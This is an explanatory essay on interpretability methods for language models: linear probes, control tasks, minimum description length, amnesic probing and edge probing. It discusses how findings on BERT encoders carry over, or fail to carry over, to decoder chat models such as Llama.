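# Carrying interpretability results from encoder classifiers to generative chat models

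## Encoder classifiers, chat models and the activations inside them

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the research on language models examines activations, the vectors that a model computes for each piece of text at each layer. Google released the text model BERT in 2018, and until about 2022 researchers usually studied it and its close relatives. They trained small classifiers on BERT's activations and drew conclusions about where the network represents grammar, meaning and facts.

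Most people who use a language model today use a chat model, which writes answers, whereas a BERT classifier assigns labels. Both are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. BERT is an encoder, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to, or take information from, the tokens on both sides of it. Chat models are generally decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, is an example of a decoder. Chat models also differ from BERT in training and size, so a conclusion about BERT may not hold for them.

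### One sentence through a transformer

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) tests BERT on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The verb "is" has to agree with the singular "author", although the plural "teachers" is closer.

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens from a fixed list, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through its layers. BERT-base, the smaller original version, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the word "author" has a different 768-number activation after each layer. Older papers call an activation a hidden state.

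Each layer adds to the vector it receives. If $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

$$x_i + a_i + m_i,$$

where $a_i$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m_i$ from its feed-forward part, a small network that works on one token at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A property can therefore remain in an activation long after the last computation that needed it. (BERT rescales the vector after each addition, so the sum is less literal there than in most decoders.)

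Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. From the activations the model computes three matrices, the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, with one row per token, and combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V .$$

To compute the row for the token "is", the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If "author" receives most of the weight, content from "author" enters the activation at "is". Every layer of BERT-base does this with 12 separate sets of matrices, called heads.

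Encoders and decoders differ in the matrix $M$, which is zero in an encoder. In a decoder, it has entries of minus infinity wherever the second token comes after the first, and the softmax turns those entries into weights of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a token can therefore draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In BERT, the activation at "author" may carry information from the later word "happy", whereas in a decoder that activation does not depend on the words that follow.

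The causal mask has no learned parameters. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) removed the causal mask from a small decoder, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, then added a mask token and trained the model as an encoder. The causal mask could then be restored without changing any weights.

### How a BERT classifier arrives at a label

BERT learned by masked-language modelling: it had to restore tokens missing from its input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the last 10% alone, because the mask token never appears when people later put the model to use. If $S$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text, training maximizes

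$$\sum_{i \in S} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

A second task, deciding whether one passage really follows another, trained the activation of a special classification token at the start of every input.

To build a classifier of film reviews, for example, an engineer adds a weight matrix $W$ to BERT-base, with a row of 768 numbers for each label. The probabilities of the labels are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, where $C$ is the last-layer activation of the classification token. Two labels add 1,536 weights to the model's existing 110 million. Training on labelled reviews then adjusts all the weights, old and new, and Devlin's team could do this for any of their tasks in an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors. Adjusting the old weights matters because, as Devlin and colleagues warn, $C$ is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before this training.

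The finished classifier computes its label in one pass, from one vector and one matrix, so anyone who wants to explain the label knows which activation it came from.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A chat model starts with next-token prediction. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training maximizes the quantity that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

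the log-probability of each token given those before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking, one in which everything to the right is hidden. The result is a base model. It continues text well, and a question may get another question as its continuation.

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first fine-tuned the base model on example conversations, raising the probability of the response given the request. They then used direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In the older method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes,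 developers fit a reward model to such pairs and use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Finally, the Olmo 3 developers used reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check many of the answers. They produced both an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first, from the same base model.

A chat model receives a conversation in a chat template, which uses fixed marker tokens to show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model uses the activation of the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 steps, and each step depends on the tokens already chosen.

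A chat model asked whether a film review is positive may give its answer in the first word or at the end of a paragraph. It has no two-label matrix to trace the answer back to.

### What changed, and why BERT against Llama settles little

The two kinds of model are very different. The right-hand column below describes the biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

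| | BERT-large | K2-Horizon 375B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | both sides | the token itself and earlier tokens |
| Pretraining objective | restore masked tokens; judge whether passages are adjacent | predict the next token |
| Post-training | none; fine-tuning for one task at a time | reinforcement learning in five domains, then supervised fine-tuning |
| Parameters | 340 million | about 375 billion, 23 billion of them active per token |
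| Layers and vector length | 24 and 1,024 | 61 and 6,144 |
| Pretraining text | 3.3 billion words | 15.1 trillion tokens |

If a researcher finds a property in the middle layers of BERT but in the late layers of a Llama chat model, any difference listed in the table could be the cause, or several at once. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier comparisons of encoders and decoders had this problem because the models differed in size, architecture, training recipe and data. To address it, the paper introduces Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same shape and were trained on the same data, up to two trillion tokens.

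Even the two models in an Ettin pair differ in both attention pattern and training objective. Bidirectional attention makes ordinary next-token prediction trivial, because information about the next token can reach the activation used to predict it. A difference between the paired models is therefore evidence about the combined effect of attention pattern and objective, and separating the two effects requires further experiments.

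For post-training, the natural comparison is between a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it. This comparison is cleaner, but it doesn't fully isolate post-training, because recent base models have often already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, and the *K2-Horizon* models were trained on conversations in their own chat template at the same stage. Size is easier to isolate, since four of the K2-Horizon models share one 22-trillion-token corpus and one pretraining recipe.

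Researchers also used different methods on encoders and decoders. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts explanation methods by architecture, lists small classifiers trained on activations under encoders, and prompting techniques and direct interventions on the network under decoders. Findings from the two literatures can therefore disagree because the studies measured different things.

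### Four strengths of claim

The claim that BERT represents whether a verb's subject is singular or plural can mean at least four things, which require different amounts of evidence.

The weakest is that the number is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while the model itself stays frozen, which is how it differs from the BERT film-review classifier. A linear probe for number computes

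$$P(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} r + b),$$

where $r$ is the activation, $\theta$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The vector $\theta$ is a direction in activation space along which number varies. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, hid the verb behind a mask token and found that probes on BERT's activations removed nearly all uncertainty about number, at the noun in every layer and at the masked verb from the middle layers on. How far one may trust a probe's accuracy is a question of controls.

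A stronger claim is that the property is localized to certain layers. At the masked verb, grammatical number was absent from the initial word vector and built up over roughly the first seven layers, which suggests that the information reaches that position in those layers. The output-layer readout, often called the logit lens, is another tool for this kind of claim. The researcher applies the model's own final word-prediction matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and checks at what depth "is" starts to score higher than "are". This needs no training, but as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, it does not establish that the model's output depends on that activation.

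To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to change that property inside the model and observe the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The author that the teachers admire" and on the same words with "authors", copies a single activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are". A known risk is that the copied activation triggers a pathway that is normally inactive. Steering adds a direction to the activations, such as one that points from singular to plural, to push the output toward "are".

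Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number instead. Erasing it at the noun harmed BERT's choice of verb form only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb did harm only after layer 9. Their probes could still decode number at the noun in the last layers, where BERT no longer relied on it. They also found that nouns and verbs encode number along different directions, since removing the verb's direction from a noun did not harm the model's performance.

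Hao and Linzen reversed the number. They trained a probe, erased the direction it had found, trained another on what remained, and went on until they had eight directions $b_1, \dots, b_8$. They then replaced each activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j b_j ,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the coordinate of $h$ along $b_j$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 wipes the number out, and 2 or more flips it. With $\alpha = 5$ at every position in layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct verbs to 84.6% incorrect ones. That is stronger evidence than a fall to 50%, which mere damage could produce. When they changed only the subject's activation, accuracy dropped to 57.5%, so by layer 8 the information had spread to other tokens. All their sentences follow one template, and they note that a failed intervention would not have proved that BERT ignores number.

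The last claim is that the property predicts behaviour, meaning that a reading of the activation forecasts what the model will do on new inputs, including its mistakes. BERT chose the wrong verb in 8.3% of Hao and Linzen's sentences before any intervention. A probe that meets this standard would output "plural" in the cases where BERT is about to choose "are" after a singular subject. Hao and Linzen report accuracy over a whole test set, which doesn't show whether a probe can do this. Showing that the model uses the property doesn't establish the claim either, because other properties can also affect the output.

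The fourth claim has little scope in an encoder classifier, because the label is one matrix multiplication away from the final activation. In a chat model, the behaviour may come hundreds of tokens after the activation that a researcher examines, and it may be a lie or a refusal rather than a verb form. The question is whether each of the main findings about encoders also holds in decoders and in instruction-tuned models, and at which of the four strengths.

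## What a probe shows and what it does not

A probe's accuracy is the usual evidence that a property is decodable, but that accuracy depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as the model. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers working on encoders developed several ways to separate these influences.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of BERT-base distinguishes nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. She takes sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, runs them through the frozen model, and stores each word's layer-6 activation $h_i$ with its tag $y_i$. She sets some sentences aside for testing. On the rest she trains a linear probe. For more than two labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

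$$P(y \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b).$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per tag and $b$ one number per tag. With 45 tags and activations of 768 numbers, the probe has 34,605 numbers to learn. Training adjusts them step by step to lower

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct tags a low probability. The second term regularizes the probe by penalizing large weights, with strength $\lambda$. The researcher then counts how many tags the probe gets right in the sentences she set aside. A nonlinear probe works the same way but has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the output, so it can also learn relations that a single matrix cannot express.

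Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and explains that a score such as 87.8% means little without a baseline for comparison. One baseline is always guessing the most frequent label, and a probe on an untrained network is harder to beat. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018 that reads text in both directions. A linear probe on its second layer tagged 96.6% of words correctly. When they used untrained layers in place of the ones that combine information across words, the probe still reached 96.3%.

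A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about a property than the text does. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that a researcher who wants to estimate this information should therefore use the most complex probe available. Most researchers instead want to know how easily a simple computation can extract the property, and a very capable probe is poorly suited to measuring that.

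### Control tasks and selectivity

The word "the" is nearly always a determiner. A probe can tag it correctly by identifying the word from the activation and memorizing its tag, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang measured this effect with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so every "author" might be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags follow no grammatical rule, a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

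They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences of newspaper text. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, come from sentences outside the training set:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

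The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and learned the meaningless task almost as well. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't help. For predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on its control.

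Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer and use them as a shortcut. If so, the small difference in accuracy would be poor evidence about where the model represents parts of speech.

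Success on random tags may not come from the probe alone, because the activations contain word identity, and a control task built on word identity partly measures how accessible that information is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

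### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the activations, a short message is enough. The length of the message reflects both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to get such a probe.

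In their online code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain. With $K$ possible labels, $B_s$ the block sent in round $s$, and $p_{s-1}$ the probe trained on all the earlier blocks, the length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)} .$$

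A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. The variational code charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid h_j)}\right].$$

Here $q_0$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $w$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $q$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the probe, and the second is the code length for the labels once Bob has the probe.

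Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. At the lowest layer, where a word's activation does not yet depend on its neighbours, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. At the next layer the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. They also tried ten probe configurations on the lowest layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

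*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) applied the variational code on a larger scale, to 290 BERT checkpoints and nine tasks, using the untrained network as the baseline. A short code shows only that a property is easy to extract, and the model may not use that property.

### Two thousand sentences in 768 and 4,096 dimensions

Take 2,000 sentences with two possible labels and one activation per sentence. A linear probe fits the labels perfectly if some flat boundary in activation space has all the points of one label on one side. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often such a boundary exists. For $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions (roughly, points with no special alignment), the share of all possible labellings that a boundary through the origin can separate is

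$$F(n,d) = 2^{\,1-n} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is also the probability that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads. If $n$ is at most $d$, the share is 1, so the probe can fit any labels whatever. At $n = 2d$ it is exactly one half. (The term $b$ in the probe frees the boundary from the origin and acts as one extra dimension, which hardly matters here.)

| | BERT-base | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
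| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per activation | 768 | 4,096 |
| Sentences up to which every labelling is separable | 768 | 4,096 |
| Sentences at which half are separable | 1,536 | 8,192 |
| Share separable with 2,000 sentences | about 1 in $10^{25}$ | all |

For BERT-base, the chance that a probe can fit 2,000 random labels perfectly equals the chance of getting fewer than 768 heads in 1,999 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22, so 768 is more than ten standard deviations below it. A probe that fits all 2,000 labels in BERT has therefore almost certainly found a real regularity, though perhaps not the one the researcher had in mind. In the Llama model, a probe can fit 2,000 random labels perfectly. The researcher would need about 10,700 sentences to have as many examples per dimension as in BERT.

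Real activations are more regular than this. Similar sentences have similar activations, and a regularized probe may miss a boundary that passes very close to the points. But the theorem still means that a perfect fit to the training data can't be treated as evidence in a wide model.

Testing on held-out data reveals when a probe has only memorized its training labels. If the labels are coin tosses, a probe that has memorized 2,000 of them will be right about half the time on new sentences. The test does not reveal a shortcut that also works on the new sentences, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where the same words recurred. Held-out scores are also less reliable when a researcher uses them to choose a layer. With 400 test sentences, chance alone gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of 32 independent layers would score about 55% on random labels. Scores from neighbouring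 layers are correlated, which shrinks the effect, but testing the chosen layer on a separate set of sentences avoids it.

Regularization makes it harder for a probe to memorize and often improves its accuracy on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang found that regularizing until training and test accuracy are close, the usual practice, was not enough to make a probe selective. Strong weight penalties or a hidden layer of only ten units could make it selective, but Hewitt and Liang had to search for the right settings.

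Regularization also affects which direction the probe finds. The 2,000 activations span at most 2,000 of the Llama model's 4,096 dimensions. The vectors perpendicular to every training activation therefore fill at least 2,096 dimensions, and adding any of them to the probe's direction $\theta$ changes none of its training scores. The penalty on large weights selects a $\theta$ with no such component. This is a sensible choice, but the labels don't determine it, and a researcher who then steers a model along $\theta$, or erases it, is relying on it. In BERT-base, 2,000 activations in general position span the whole space, so no nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

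### Properties a model keeps without needing them

Width may also change what the model retains. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent encoders to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they varied the encoder's width from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the narrower encoders kept less information about the "c". Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its accuracy.

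They found the same kind of incidental information in real text. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one encoder only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. A probe recovered tense with 82.79% accuracy from the first encoder and 82.93% from the second, where guessing gives 50%. The words that carried tense in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data, so memorized words can't explain the result.

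Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialise the encoders. With random initial vectors, accuracy in a similar comparison fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Ravichander and colleagues tested bag-of-words and recurrent encoders and left transformers for later work. The confound they identified seems at least as serious in an instruction-tuned model, though, because its activations already contain information that pretraining put there to help predict text. Finding a property there with a probe does not establish that the model's behaviour as an assistant depends on it.

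### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it and measuring the damage. They erased the directions of one linear probe after another, as Hao and Linzen later did, until no new probe beat guessing the most frequent label by more than one point. They then passed the altered last-layer activations to BERT's word-prediction matrix. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

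The results in percent, with the words visible to BERT rather than masked:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

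Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after they removed that information. Across the six properties they tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. Six cases are too few to establish that no correlation exists, but the phrase-end result is enough to show that a model need not use information at the layer where a probe can decode it. The model may still use that information at other layers. When they masked the words and intervened in the middle of the network, removing phrase ends did some harm, most of it at layer 6.

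The evidence on part of speech is convincing, because removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than five points. The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7% suggests. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves very little of the activation, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. With masked words, both the real and the random removal left accuracy at 4.67%. When they supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, so the removal for grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

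Removing almost any linguistic property should do some damage. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, used information theory to argue that erasing a property worsens word prediction, and does so more when the property depends more strongly on the text. The damage therefore matters only to the extent that it exceeds the damage from a good control. A finding of no damage also needs careful interpretation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that erasing a single direction does not test whether a model needs a property. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, as happened repeatedly in the procedure above.

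### Predicting the activation from the properties

All these methods start from the activation and try to recover a label. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction. Their encoding probe takes known features of a word and reconstructs the activation, using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For BERT, the features were syntactic ones, such as part of speech and depth in the parse tree, and a static word vector to represent the word itself. The score is the share of variance that the features leave unexplained,

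$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error of the reconstruction and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total squared variation of the activations. The researchers then left out one group of features at a time and refitted the regression. The rise in $UV$ measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

An ordinary probe may decode part of speech only because word identity predicts it. Measuring how much variance in the activations goes unexplained when a set of features is left out addresses this weakness. In BERT, leaving out the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even with the word vectors included, so word identity, at least as those vectors capture it, does not account for all of the syntax in the activations. Leaving out the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more.

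The clearest contrast between decoding and encoding probes came from wav2vec2, a speech model. An ordinary decoding probe on the base version identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, so a property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of an activation.

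Width is less of a problem for the encoding probe. It fits a separate regression for each number in the activation, and each regression has as many weights as there are features, whether the activation has 768 numbers or 4,096. Shen and colleagues also had about 180,000 examples for BERT. Their ranking of feature groups is less reliable, because larger groups explain more. When they compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 for wav2vec2, only about 57% of the lexical contribution remained. They consider comparisons of the same features across models more robust. The method is observational, so it can't establish that a model uses the features, and they didn't test it on a decoder.

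### The same safeguards on a chat model

The formulas apply to any activation, but most of the safeguards must be redesigned before they mean the same thing in a chat model. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara note that researchers have tested recent large models on only a small set of tasks.

Control tasks need the most rethinking. Belinkov pointed out that they suit properties of words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Many labels of interest in a chat model, such as whether an answer is deceptive, apply to a whole statement. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task simply as random labels on inputs. If every input is different, any probe trained on such labels will score at chance on new inputs, so selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance. *Refit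 the Probe* used a control of this type, shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs, and the control scores stayed at the baseline, as expected. Such a control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not a shortcut that occurs in both.

A better control targets the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching with an activation from a reasoning chain would succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeeded more often than patches from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore used two controls. The first gave all activations at a position the same random label, and the second shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control,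 by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deceptive answers, the shortcut might be the question's topic, and a control could give each topic a random label.

Choosing held-out data requires more care with a decoder than with an encoder. Because of the causal mask, two conversations that start with the same words have identical activations until they diverge. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe on those early tokens is tested on the same activations it was trained on. Splitting the data by sentence, which is adequate for most work on BERT, does not prevent this.

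Description length carries over best to chat models, as long as it is used to compare labels for the same activations. Comparing BERT with a Llama model is harder because the first blocks of the online code may contain far fewer examples than the wider model has dimensions. The description length then depends on the model's width as well as on what its activations encode.

In amnesic probing, the random control becomes too easy to beat in larger models. Removing $k$ random directions removes on average $k/d$ of the variance. For the 264 directions that Elazar and colleagues counted for part of speech, that is 34% in BERT-base but only 6% in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The directions a probe finds could then look important only because they carry more variance than random ones, so a fair control would have to remove as much variance as the real intervention. The outcome is also harder to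 define for a chat model. Elazar and colleagues checked one predicted word per altered activation, but a chat model's reply may take hundreds of steps. The researcher has to decide at which steps to erase the property and what would count as damage to the answer.

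## The order in which linguistic information appears across layers

Before neural networks took over language processing, programs that analysed text usually worked as a pipeline, in which each component relied on the output of earlier ones. One component tagged each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones found names, identified who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to what they referred to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported the same sequence in the layers of BERT. This result became a common picture of how transformers process language, with grammar in the early layers and meaning in the later ones.

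### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues compared eight tasks with a single method, called edge probing. It turns each task into a question about one or two spans, where a span is a word or a run of neighbouring words. For the sentence "Anna sold the engine of the car because she needed money", the questions could look like this:

| Task | Span or spans | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | sold | past-tense verb |
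| Constituents | the engine of the car | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | sold; engine | direct object |
| Named entities | Anna | person |
| Semantic roles | sold; Anna | the one who acts |
| Coreference | Anna; she | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | sold; Anna | acted on purpose, knew what she was doing |
| Relation classification | engine; car | part and whole |

BERT stays frozen, and the probe is a small neural network that receives only the activations inside the spans. When it classifies whether "Anna" and "she" are the same person, it has no access to the seven words in between. It can use information about those words only if BERT's attention has already moved that information into the two activations.

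### Two ways to give a task a layer number

A probe can be trained on each layer separately, but Tenney and colleagues wanted a single number for each task that would show where in the network the relevant information sits. They used two measures, each of which gives such a number.

For the centre of gravity, the probe receives a mixture of all the layers. The input for token $i$ and task $\tau$ is

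$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)} ,$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$ and layer 0 is the word vector before any attention. The probe learns the mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$, which are positive and add up to one, together with the scale $\gamma_\tau$. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)} .$$

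The expected layer uses a series of probes. Probe $P^{(0)}$ sees only layer 0, $P^{(1)}$ sees a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full network. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}} .$$

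Suppose a model has four layers, and two tasks give the following invented results. Scores are in percent.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task A, score with layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| Task A, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Task B, score with layers up to this one | 60 | 62 | 68 | 78 | 80 |
| Task B, mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

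Task A gains 8, 4, 2 and 0 points at layers 1 to 4, so its expected layer is $(1 \cdot 8 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 0)/14$, or about 1.6. Its centre of gravity is $0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.7$. Task B has an expected layer of 2.6 and a centre of gravity of 2.85. Both statistics put A before B, but the expected layers differ by about one layer and the centres of gravity by only 0.15.

The expected layer leaves out any accuracy a task already has at layer 0. In the example, Task A reaches 80% at layer 0, so its expected layer of 1.6 describes only the 14 points it gains afterward. The expected layer can also fall between the layers where a task improves. If a task made half its gains at layer 1 and half at layer 4, its expected layer would be 2.5, even though it gained nothing at layers 2 or 3.

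### The order in BERT

Tenney and colleagues found that, averaged over the test data, the tasks followed the classical order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, then coreference. Syntactic tasks put most of their mixing weight on a few layers, while semantic information was spread across much of the network. For proto-roles and relation classification, the weights were close to uniform and the probes kept improving through nearly all the layers, so a single layer number means little for those two tasks.

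The two statistics pointed to different depths. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the biggest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in roughly layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, because a probe can guess many of the labels from shallow statistics and only the harder examples need the deeper layers. The mixing weights tended to peak at or just after the last layers that still improved the score. The question of where BERT represents syntax therefore has at least two answers, the layer by which the probe can label most examples correctly and the layer it weights most heavily.

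Part-of-speech tagging shows how much shortcuts matter. At layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe already got 89% of the tags right. Part-of-speech tagging's place at the start of the sequence therefore depends on roughly the remaining tenth of the examples.

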